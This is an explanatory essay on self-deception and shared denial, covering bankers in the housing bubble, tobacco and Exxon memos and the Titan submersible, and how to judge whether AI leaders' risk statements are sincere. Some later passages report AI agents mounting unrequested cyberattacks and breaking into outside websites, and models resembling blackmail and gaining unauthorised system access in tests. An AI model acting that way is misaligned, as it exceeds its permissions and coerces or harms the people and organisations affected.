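If her colleague accepts the news, she does best to accept it too. Denial would give her 5 in pleasant anticipation, but she would lose 1 by working and 5 from the damage her work does. If her colleague denies the news and keeps working, she will lose 5 whatever she does. If she accepts the news, she also dreads that loss and so loses another 2.5. Denial spares her the dread and restores the pleasant anticipation, so she denies the news too. Both end up with −6, although both would have had 0 if they had accepted the news.

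Let L be what one person's work is worth after bad news, a the share of it that goes to the other person, and s the weight of anticipation. In the example, these are −10, ½ and ½. A colleague's denial then changes the temptation to deny by

−s × a × L

which is 2.5 here. Denial therefore spreads when L is negative, meaning that continued work does harm. When L is positive, denial limits itself. If each person's work still created 1 after bad news, a colleague who kept working would make the truth easier to face, and the temptation to deny would fall by 0.25.

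People who know that they tend to ignore bad news will partly distrust their own good mood. For them, Bénabou gives a stricter condition under which a group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial:

(1 − q)(H − L) < a × (−L)

H is what one person's work is worth after good news, and q is the chance of good news. In the example, if q is 90%, the left side is 2 and the right side is 5, so the condition holds. Both outcomes can then last if anticipation matters enough to make denial tempting, but not so much that people would deny the news whatever others did. A weight of ½ is in this range.

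An AI company could meet the condition when the bad news is that its product could cause a catastrophe, because every colleague who carries on makes the prospect worse for the others. If the news is only that the product will earn less than its developers hoped, their continued work probably still helps, and denial limits itself. Bénabou expects shared delusion to be most common in ventures that involve new and complex technology and are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, especially where people can't easily leave.

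In this model, employees tend to adopt their leader's realism or denial, but they influence the leader much less. This is because an employee can lose her job over a chief executive's mistake, while the chief executive loses little if one employee works harder than the facts justify.

The evidence for the model is mainly case studies, such as the official investigations of the two space shuttle disasters, and data on how people behaved in bubbles, including bankers' own home purchases. The University of Antwerp project *From self-justification to groupthink*, which runs from November 2025 to 2029, includes experiments on how people remember collective decisions.

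### What corrects a false belief

Paying people to be accurate sometimes helps. Zimmermann found that it reduced motivated reasoning, and Brunnermeier and Parker expect beliefs to become more accurate as errors do more harm. But a tenfold increase in the prize for accuracy had no clear effect on the debaters. In both experiments in *Reducing cheap talk?*, people paid for correctly predicting what they would remember became markedly overconfident.

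Quick and clear feedback isn't always enough either, since the store managers received a precise ranking every quarter. Feedback may work better when people have the record in front of them. Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, found that investors remembered their returns as better than they had been. Showing them their past returns reduced both their overconfidence and how often they traded.

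People who are free to object can also break up shared denial, but colleagues may not want to hear them. In the example, once both colleagues have done the work, they can no longer undo the damage, and hearing the truth would replace a pleasant feeling worth 5 with dread worth 5, so they would rather silence anyone who tells them. Bénabou concludes that organisations should protect whistleblowers and dissent before any bad news arrives. Denial becomes less attractive if the colleagues know in advance that someone may force them to face the truth. In the example, a 15% chance of this would make accepting the news as good as denying it, even if the other colleague is in denial.

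### Why years without a catastrophe teach little

Suppose a store manager thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top fifth each quarter, when her real chance is 20%. Missing it five times in a row would be strong evidence against her belief, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if she were right and about 33% of the time if her chance were 20%.

An AI leader who puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 2% gets no such evidence. Five years without a catastrophe would happen 99.5% of the time if the risk were 0.1% and 90% of the time if it were 2%. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now put a 52% chance on the lower one, so the quiet years slightly favour the wrong estimate. They are also weak evidence about the next system if it is much more capable than earlier ones.

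A catastrophe would show an optimistic leader that she was wrong, but too late for her to correct the decisions that led to it. Paying her to be accurate has the same problem as betting on extinction, because nobody may be left to pay or collect. Smaller accidents and failed safety tests provide evidence in time, but a leader who wants to stay optimistic can dismiss the accidents as unusual or the tests as unreliable.

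One partial remedy is to ask leaders for forecasts that others can soon check, such as how many safety tests a new model will fail. A leader who keeps predicting too few failures gives others reason to distrust her estimate of catastrophe, though she could still be wrong about catastrophe even if she predicted the failures well. Critics can also challenge her estimate without waiting for a disaster, but whether she listens may depend on how much she and her colleagues have already staked on being right.

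## What insiders believed in bubbles and product-risk controversies

Most of the experiments on self-serving beliefs lasted between an hour and a month, with little money at stake. Bankers, cigarette makers and the builder of a deep-sea submersible spent years assuring others that something was safe when it wasn't, and their livelihoods depended on it. Some of them left evidence of what they privately believed.

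### How to tell what someone believed

A banker who sells mortgage investments and expects house prices to crash has a reason to keep quiet, because her bonus depends on sales. She has no such reason to buy herself a second home. What people do with their own money, homes and bodies is better evidence of their beliefs than what they tell customers. Emails and memos they didn't expect outsiders to read can also show what they believed, although people also write to colleagues to complain, persuade or protect themselves.

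A purchase shows only that the buyer thought the chance of a loss was below some limit. Suppose a $1 million home will either gain 10% or lose 30%. Someone who cares only about the money will buy it if she puts the chance of a loss below 25%. If living there is also worth $50,000 to her, she will buy it if she puts the chance below 37.5%, so she might buy it even though she expects to lose money. Researchers can allow for this by comparing her with people who like houses just as much but know less about mortgages.

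### Wall Street managers and their own homes

House prices in 20 large American urban areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30% by 2011. Banks had contributed to the boom through securitization, which means bundling mortgages and selling investors claims on the repayments. Afterward, many people suspected that the bankers had known a crash was coming.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, checked whether people in the securitization business had protected themselves. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in early 2006, and used public records to trace the homes each one bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. They compared these managers with 400 analysts at similar financial firms who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age who worked in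 the same places but didn't practise property law.

Managers who saw the crash coming could have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least stopped buying them. We would also expect them to have chosen cheaper homes relative to their incomes, since a housing crash would end their bonuses too, and to have done better than other people on their property deals.

| | Securitization managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
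|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Second homes bought or moves to more expensive homes, per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Average price of homes bought in 2004–2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Return from trading homes, compared with keeping those owned in 2000 | −3.8% | −2.0% | −2.0% |

The managers showed no sign of foreseeing the crash. Their home buying differed most clearly from the analysts' in 2005, when they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts. The gap in purchases was even wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York. The managers also lost significantly more than the analysts by trading homes. The differences between the managers and the lawyers were mostly too small to be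 sure of.

Large bonuses might explain some of this. Among people who bought homes, the managers' average income rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, while the analysts' rose by 16%. But if the managers had known the bonuses would end, they should have spent cautiously relative to their incomes, and they didn't. In 2007 and 2008, they were also much more likely than the others to sell the homes they had bought during the boom. Managers who had lost their jobs did more of the selling, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

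Managers who issued mortgage investments did about 6 percentage points worse with their own homes than managers who bought such investments. Managers at companies whose shares fell furthest in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, did about 7 points worse than those at the companies that held up best. These gaps fit the idea that people come to believe what they are paid to sell, but optimists may simply have been more likely to take those jobs. Cheng and colleagues mention Bénabou's model of contagious denial as a possible cause, but their tests can't separate it from other explanations.

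The study measured beliefs about the places where well-paid people buy homes, not about the risky "subprime" loans that first went bad. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see the managers' other investments, so they can't rule out that some managers bet against housing elsewhere, although such bets were difficult and expensive. Failing to foresee the crash doesn't prove bias, since someone who weighed the evidence correctly might also have missed it. But some managers bought so much more than other people did, which is harder to explain without excessive optimism.

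### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

Chief executives might have known things that their managers didn't. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the heads of 95 large American banks and could trace the share dealings of 88. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. More than three quarters of the chief executives reported no sales of these shares in 2007 or 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no transactions that hedged against a fall in the price. The average loss on their shares was $31.5 million, and the median was $5.1 million. Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake tended to do worse in the crisis, so having more to lose evidently didn't make them see the danger.

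These losses are good evidence that most bank chiefs didn't expect a crash. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, argue that the chiefs could still have had a motive to take too much risk. They looked at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, and added up what the top five executives at each had taken out since 2000.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008, in millions of 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
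|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Value of their holdings in 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost $931 million on paper between the share price's peak and the bankruptcy. But he had already received about $523 million from bonuses and share sales, more than the roughly $301 million his holdings were worth in 2000. Both executive teams sold more shares between 2000 and 2007 than they still held in 2008, and nobody had to repay a bonus.

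An executive in this position can gain from a risk she fully understands. Suppose a strategy lets her take out an extra $10 million a year but carries a 10% chance each year of making her remaining $60 million in shares worthless. The risk costs her $6 million a year on average, so the strategy is still worth it to her. She has a 53% chance of getting through six years without a collapse. If a collapse comes, she will be holding many worthless shares, just as an executive who never saw the danger would be.

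Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives at both banks didn't foresee the collapse, because otherwise they would have sold all the shares they could. They also accept that the executives may have been so optimistic that their pay didn't affect their decisions.

Some senior bankers seem to have had doubts. Akin, Marín and Peydró (2020), in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, looked at insiders' sales of their own banks' shares before house prices peaked in mid-2006. Banks whose top five executives had sold more did worse in the crisis. Among banks that were heavily exposed to housing, a one-standard-deviation increase in these sales was associated with a return about 13 percentage points lower. Sales by independent directors and less senior officers didn't predict a bank's performance. The executives who sold more shares did not reduce their banks' exposure to property, and Akin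 and colleagues conclude that these executives knew their banks were taking excessive risks.

Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, dates the change of mind later. Before 2006, insiders at banks with high exposure to housing traded like insiders at other banks. From mid-2006, when house prices had begun to fall, they were 20% more likely to sell than the others. This suggests that they revised an honest opinion when the evidence changed.

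Fahlenbrach and Stulz tracked share sales only from 2007, so they would have missed anyone who sold in 2005. In an earlier version of their paper, Akin and colleagues point out that insiders with damaging information have a reason to sell early and then stop, because selling just before a crash invites prosecution. Even so, someone who sells more shares than usual may think only that the shares are somewhat overpriced. Most bank chiefs were probably sincere optimists, while a minority at the riskiest banks had enough doubts to sell some shares but not to change what their banks were doing.

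### Private papers that contradicted public assurances

In January 1954, the main American cigarette companies told newspaper readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful. Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research a year earlier and concluded that it tended to confirm the link. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories and reported that almost everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963, Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at another cigarette company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

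Three decades later, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, ruled that the major companies had deceived the public for decades.

The documents show that scientists and at least one senior lawyer knew the truth, but they are weaker evidence of what the seven executives who testified in 1994 believed. An executive could have convinced himself that cigarettes weren't addictive by defining addiction so narrowly that only drugs like heroin counted. Prosecutors never charged any of the seven with perjury, and their beliefs would have been hard to prove. Knowing whether they smoked wouldn't settle the question, because an addicted smoker may keep smoking despite knowing the danger.

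Some share analysts contradicted themselves more directly during the dot-com boom, when investors drove the price of internet companies to extreme levels before the crash of 2000. Henry Blodget, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, called the internet company InfoSpace a "piece of junk" in an email while the bank was giving InfoSpace's shares its highest rating. Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, published this and similar emails in 2002. Analysts had a reason to flatter companies because their employers wanted to sell those companies other services. In 2003 Blodget paid $4 million to settle regulators' charges without admitting or denying them, and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

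Yet Blodget reportedly put $700,000 of his own money into technology shares in early 2000 and lost most of it. A person can know that a product is bad and still believe in the industry. The same may have been true in the mortgage business. Cheng and colleagues note that lawsuits turned up emails in which people who put together mortgage investments dismissed them as garbage. Those people could still have expected house prices to keep rising.

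Exxon's scientists had a harder task than judging one company's shares, because they were forecasting warming that had mostly not happened yet. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average, they predicted warming of 0.2°C per decade, about the same as independent scientists' forecasts. Their average skill score was 72%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming. In 1999, however, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, publicly dismissed climate projections as the product of unproven models or speculation.

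The accuracy scores show that the scientists did good work, but nobody could have calculated those scores in the 1980s. Raymond may have sincerely distrusted the models, even though his company's researchers were using them. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. Its scientists published much of their climate research in journals, but its leaders expressed far more doubt than the research supported.

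### An optimist who risked his own life

Stockton Rush ran OceanGate, which charged passengers up to $250,000 to visit the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called the *Titan*. Submersible hulls are normally made of metal or acrylic, but much of the *Titan*'s hull was carbon fibre. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed during a dive, killing Rush and his four passengers.

Rush had received several warnings. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, reported serious safety problems, and the company fired him. Two months later, more than three dozen people from the industry signed a letter warning that the company's approach could end in catastrophe. Rush told another expert that such claims were baseless and that he took them as a personal insult.

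Rush seems to have believed that the *Titan* was safe. According to a transcript of the meeting about Lochridge's report, he said that he had no desire to die and that diving in the *Titan* would be "one of the safest things I will ever do". He then piloted it himself, though he could have hired another pilot if he had only been pretending to trust the hull. He might have knowingly accepted a high risk because he liked danger, but his private remarks make a sincere mistake more likely.

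Early success probably strengthened Stockton Rush's confidence. The *Titan* reached the *Titanic* 13 times in 2021 and 2022, but even if each dive had carried a 5% risk of disaster, there would have been a 51% chance of completing all 13 safely. Repeated dives can also weaken a hull.

The US Coast Guard concluded in an August 2025 report that the deaths aboard the *Titan* were preventable. It blamed the submersible's inadequate design, inspection and maintenance, and a workplace where employees feared losing their jobs if they raised concerns. After a July 2022 dive on which people aboard heard a loud bang, OceanGate's sensors recorded a change in the hull, but the company didn't properly investigate and used the hull again. In a separate investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board found that OceanGate had misread this data and so didn't know the hull was damaged.

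The Coast Guard also concluded that Rush's negligence contributed to his passengers' deaths, and would have recommended referring him to prosecutors if he had survived. His sincerity doesn't excuse him, because he had a duty to check whether his belief was true.

### Why some insiders knew and others didn't

Insiders were more likely to know the truth when they could check it directly. Scientists could study nicotine's effects in a laboratory, and an analyst could see that a company's business was weak. But few bankers had experienced a nationwide crash in house prices, and no test inside a bank could settle whether one would happen. OceanGate had sensor data that pointed to a problem, but it had driven away some of the people who might have insisted on acting on that data. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is more like forecasting house prices than taking a laboratory measurement,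 which makes sincere optimism among AI executives more plausible. They may still know about specific failures in their own systems.

Conclusions about what insiders believed also depend on which insiders are studied. Company scientists wrote many of the tobacco and Exxon papers, while executives made the public statements. An executive who never reads her scientists' reports can sincerely say something that the scientists know is false. At the banks, share sales by the top five executives predicted trouble, but sales by less senior officers didn't, so studying only middle managers could understate what people at a bank knew. Studying only chief executives could also understate it, because top executives rarely wrote the emails that dismissed mortgage investments as garbage.

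Cheng and colleagues studied mid-level managers because these managers priced the investments and made many of the important decisions. They cite a later case at JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive, Jamie Dimon, learned relatively late about the large risks that traders had taken.

### Famous cases are not a sample

Lawsuits exposed many of the incriminating documents, and people sue when they suspect wrongdoing. Suppose 100 companies face warnings about their products, and insiders at 20 privately agree with the warnings. If lawsuits expose the papers of half of those 20 but only one in twenty of the other 80, the public will see ten cases of concealment and four of sincere belief. Concealment would then make up 71% of the known cases, although only 20% of the companies had done it.

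The evidence about sincere optimists is also skewed toward disasters. Investigators examined Rush's emails and decisions because the *Titan* imploded. No one would have investigated an equally stubborn inventor whose vessel never failed, and people might now admire his persistence. Rush's case shows that someone can stake his life on a mistaken belief that also helps his business, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

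Cheng and colleagues avoided much of this problem. They drew their managers from a conference list that predated the crash, regardless of whether anyone had accused them of wrongdoing, and compared them with other people. Their study is therefore better evidence of how common sincere optimism was than any of the famous cases, but it covers only one industry during one boom.

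## Telling strategic projection from private belief in AI leaders' statements

The tobacco companies' memos and the bankers' house purchases became public years later. The public knows less about what the heads of AI companies privately believe, and must rely mostly on what they choose to say. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for outside controls on AI, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears behind them "made up". Critics accuse both camps of saying what suits their businesses.

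### Four states behind one statement

Suppose an AI leader tells investors that the chance of a catastrophe is 2%. She could be in any of four states.

- **Calibrated and candid.** She believes the figure is 2%, and that is a fair reading of the evidence.
- **Sincerely mistaken.** She believes it is 2%, but the evidence supports 20%. She has overlooked something or reasoned badly, and would have made the same mistake if she had nothing to gain from it.
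- **Self-deceived.** She believes it is 2% although the evidence supports 20%, because the belief is useful or comforting to her.
- **Projecting.** She privately thinks it is 20%, and says 2% for its effect on the audience.

A leader who warns of a 20% chance of catastrophe could be in any of these states too. For example, she might have talked herself into a fear that makes her work seem important, or she might privately think the chance is 2% and hope the warning will bring attention or favourable laws.

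Evidence that a leader is sincere rules out strategic projection but not self-deception. Stockton Rush gave about the strongest evidence of sincerity possible when he piloted the *Titan* submersible himself, and he was wrong about its hull. Self-deceived leaders also mean what they say, so judging whether a leader's belief is sound requires examining the reasons for it.

| Evidence | What it can help to show | What it leaves open |
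|---|---|---|
| Private papers, and acts that cost the leader something | Whether she is projecting | Whether her belief is right |
| Statements from before she had a stake | Whether she held the belief before it could profit her | Whether she still holds it, and whether it is right |
| Changes of view, compared with the dates of news and funding | Whether her view follows the evidence or the money | Whether a view that follows the money is sincere |
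| Different words to different audiences | Whether she adjusts what she says | Which version she believes |
| Forecasts that others can soon check | Whether her judgement is generally reliable | Whether she is right, or candid, about catastrophe |

Self-deception and honest error are the hardest to tell apart, because doing so requires knowing what the leader would have believed without the incentive. The debating study could measure this because the tournaments assigned sides at random. AI leaders are not randomly assigned to their jobs, so it may be impossible to tell self-deception from honest error in any single leader.

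### How far a statement should move an observer

As an illustration, suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to privately consider the risk low or high, and the leader then says it is low. Suppose also that 90% of leaders who consider the risk low say so, as do 60% of those who consider it high. Out of 100 leaders of each kind, 150 would say the risk is low, and 90 of those would believe it. The observer's estimate that this leader believes the risk is low should therefore rise from 50% to only 60%.

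Hearing the statement again adds almost no evidence, because a leader who will say something once because it is convenient will usually say it ten times. Counting each repetition as new evidence would wrongly raise the figure to 98% after ten of them.

A public warning that requires a leader to give up money or power is more informative. Suppose there are 100 worried leaders and 100 unworried ones, and that 40 of the worried leaders give such a warning, as do 10 of the unworried ones for some other reason. Of the 50 leaders who give the warning, 40 are worried, so the chance that a particular one is worried rises from 50% to 80%. The absence of a warning is much less informative, lowering the chance only to 40%, because most worried leaders don't give one either.

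A warning is strong evidence of private worry only if it does the leader more harm than good. If it also attracted customers or favourable rules, so that 30% of unworried leaders would give it, the chance that a leader who gave it was worried would rise only to 57%. The evidence on whether investors reward or punish warnings is too thin to show which case is closer to the truth.

How bankers handled their own money was a good test of their beliefs, but the same test works badly for beliefs about extinction. An AI leader who expects extinction has no safer asset to buy, so she may keep her shares however frightened she is.

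### What they said before they had a stake

Elon Musk's 2014 warning about AI can't have been a sales pitch for OpenAI or xAI, because neither existed yet. He told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype* places the remark before the founding of OpenAI, which he helped to start, and his AI company xAI came later still.

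In early 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, Sam Altman wrote two blog posts about machine intelligence, which the forum post *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints in full. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that it wouldn't need to be evil to be dangerous, because it might wipe people out while pursuing an unrelated goal. He asked governments to monitor companies' progress and to require safeguards, such as doing the most advanced work on computers cut off from any network. The posts are good evidence that his concern predated OpenAI, though not by long.

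Dario Amodei's record complicates Alexander's claim that the leaders now warning about AI gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. In October 2013 Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, joined a strategy discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there, described an AI that is meant to make people happy but counts smiles instead, and so fills the universe with smiling faces. According to the summary by MIRI (2014), Amodei found this class of failure implausible. He also thought it should not be too hard to examine the inner workings of an AI that only answers questions. In MIRI's transcript, he doubts that AI built from parts nobody understands internally "would necessarily be dangerous".

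So Amodei took the subject seriously in 2013, but he was arguing against some of the gloomier views in the discussion. His concern is clearer in later records. Altman thanked several people, especially Amodei, for reading drafts of the 2015 posts. The blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, sought him out as a machine-learning researcher worried about AI risk. Amodei was working for OpenAI by then, but Anthropic was not founded until 2021.

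Yann LeCun was also dismissing fears of extinction before his current company, when he worked for Meta, though Meta was an AI developer too. Huang has run Nvidia since 1993, so there is no period without a stake to compare with, and this test gives no evidence for or against him.

### What changed once they ran companies

Altman's position on regulation has changed more than once. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, notes that Altman argued that regulation would hinder AI companies before he joined the warnings of September 2026. He could have opposed particular laws without becoming any less afraid, although this looks like a retreat from his 2015 posts and then a return to them. Even in 2015, he thought that governments often over-regulate technology, and he wanted rules with "minimal drag on innovation". To tell whether running a company changed his estimate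 of the risk, one would need his figures from several dates, before and after OpenAI raised money.

Amodei's change of position in 2026 is easier to follow. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked for limited rules and said that stronger measures would need stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models. His stated reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He had said in advance what sort of evidence would change his mind, and he cited evidence of that sort when he changed it, as one would expect from someone whose view follows the facts.

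Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares in those months. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts, analysts and former government evaluators thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Either the new evidence or the coming share sale could explain the timing, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered.

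A newsletter, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, describes a change in the other direction, Anthropic's loosening of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which implied the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The newsletter stresses that each loosening came at a higher valuation. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the valuation kept rising and almost any later change would have come at a higher one. Anthropic had also stated in the policy from the start that it might revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. The loosening suggests that the company will give up less for safety than some of its staff had believed, but its leaders could be just as worried as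 before.

### Acts that cost something

A leader who calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing unless her rivals do too. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. Of the three steps in his September plan, Anthropic committed to taking only one on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. This is a real sacrifice, because the evaluators can report incidents the company would rather keep quiet. But it is more a test of whether Anthropic is candid about its failures than of whether its leaders fear extinction.

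A worried leader could still have a good reason not to slow down alone. In Gan's example, one company's restraint lowered the risk far less than a speed limit that all three companies followed. Many worried leaders would therefore probably refuse to slow down first, as would unworried ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders could check this if Anthropic published the figures. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely, but this promise depends on a belief that outsiders can't observe. The company's dispute with the Pentagon clearly hurt it, which shows a willingness to accept harm for a principle. But the dispute concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is little evidence of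 what the company's leaders believe about extinction risk.

OpenAI can also point to a costly act. When the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings, a spokesperson noted that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. But agents from leading AI companies had been breaking into outside websites, and a careful manager might pause training for that reason without fearing for humanity.

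The clearest sacrifices have come from employees. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars when he left Anthropic in September. No current head of a large AI company has done anything comparable. A company head can tell herself that someone less careful would replace her if she left, but this is a much weaker reason for a junior researcher to stay. Her staying doesn't show whether the argument is sound or just convenient.

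### Private records and former staff

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of its founders' early emails public. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email is consistent with Altman's public posts from a few months earlier. But it is weaker evidence of his private beliefs than a diary would be, because he may have written it to appeal to Musk, who was rich, a possible funder, and had already compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

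Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of events inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI developers working with an international body. Amodei was therefore pressing the same concern inside the company that he expressed in public. Hedley also recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how they could raise money and win. If that memory is accurate, it shows what Brockman asked about in those meetings, but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

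Other former employees disagree about what the warnings are for. Coxon insisted that the fear among people building AI was real, not a marketing stunt. According to The State of AI, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harm that AI already does, for example in war. Shoker's point is about who benefits from the warnings, but leaders can benefit from warnings they believe. Coxon's testimony is more direct evidence of belief, but people who resign in public are not typical of the staff, and he could judge his colleagues' beliefs better than his chief executive's.

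Outside experts can think AI leaders are sincere about the danger and still disagree about whether it is real. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the theory that the warnings are a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades older than the companies. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product (openparliament.ca). The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, thinks that agents built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own, but he guesses that Altman and Amodei believe in the danger as part of an almost religious ideology about technology. On his account they are sincerely mistaken or self-deceived, so evidence of their sincerity would not answer his argument.

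### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essays

Amodei writes essays for the public and officials, and Anthropic wrote its prospectus for investors. If the company told investors that the danger was smaller than Amodei says in his essays, that would be a sign of strategic projection to one of the two audiences.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of AI "quite a lot" in its S-1, the form that contains the prospectus. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and "only in the passive voice", and treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine. He thinks it also understates how much it would give up for safety, because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal business.

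Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reads the same filing differently, calling it "unusually candid". Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic disclosed that models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It also warned that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. But length is a poor measure of candour about catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

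The size of the gap depends on which essay one compares with the prospectus. In January, Amodei described ways in which an AI might come to think it should exterminate humanity, such as deciding that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. The prospectus describes the danger more generally, as AI that might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". But Amodei also offered reassurance in the January essay. He rejected "doomerism", denied that AI turning against people was inevitable, or even probable, "from first principles", and said humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully. Quartz read that essay as a positioning statement as well as a threat assessment. The prospectus contrasts more sharply with the September essay, in which Amodei wrote in the first person that companies must slow down.

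The usual reply to Mowshowitz is that the document's form explains its tone. Lawyers draft the list of risks, and they write that something "could" or "may" happen whatever the company's executives believe. A definite estimate, such as Amodei's 10–25%, would invite shareholder lawsuits if it later looked wrong. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word a risk of ending civilisation. Mowshowitz himself calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate. If 95% of companies would use cautious legal language whether or not their leaders were worried, reading it should not change an observer's opinion.

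Legal drafting explains the prospectus's grammar better than its emphasis, since lawyers don't forbid a company from saying more about a risk. But even a deliberate difference in emphasis wouldn't show which version Amodei believes. Mowshowitz takes the essays as the truer account. The State of AI suggests a reason to trust the prospectus more: for years Anthropic risked little by talking about existential risk, and doing so helped set it apart from rivals, while it is legally liable for what it tells investors. But companies risk legal claims mainly for what they leave out, so a company sacrifices little by mentioning extinction in a prospectus.

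OpenAI's prospectus should be a useful comparison with Anthropic's, because different lawyers will write it under a different chief executive. If the two describe catastrophe in much the same way, legal convention is probably the main reason. A clear difference would suggest that the companies had a choice about the wording.

### Huang's charge, and his own interest

Huang has been the bluntest in accusing others of projection. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, reports that Huang told an investors' conference on 10 September that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Ten days later he told CBS that the warnings about the end of the world made no sense to him, so the people giving them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he said he didn't know what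 their motives were.

That last remark is accurate, and it undercuts the one before it. Huang offered no email, former colleague or contradictory statement as evidence. He did make one checkable claim, that the people warning about AI want relief from existing laws rather than more laws. The claim has some basis, because Amodei wrote in his September essay that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. But it is wrong about what Amodei wants. In the same essay he asked governments to make other developers accept outside evaluators, and in November he proposed compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits.

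Huang also has a financial interest because, as Bomey points out, he can sell more chips the more AI grows and the less governments restrict it. If a financial interest proved insincerity, both his reassurance and the warnings would be insincere. By the arithmetic above, his reassurance should hardly change anyone's mind, because most people who sell chips would say the same whether or not they were worried.

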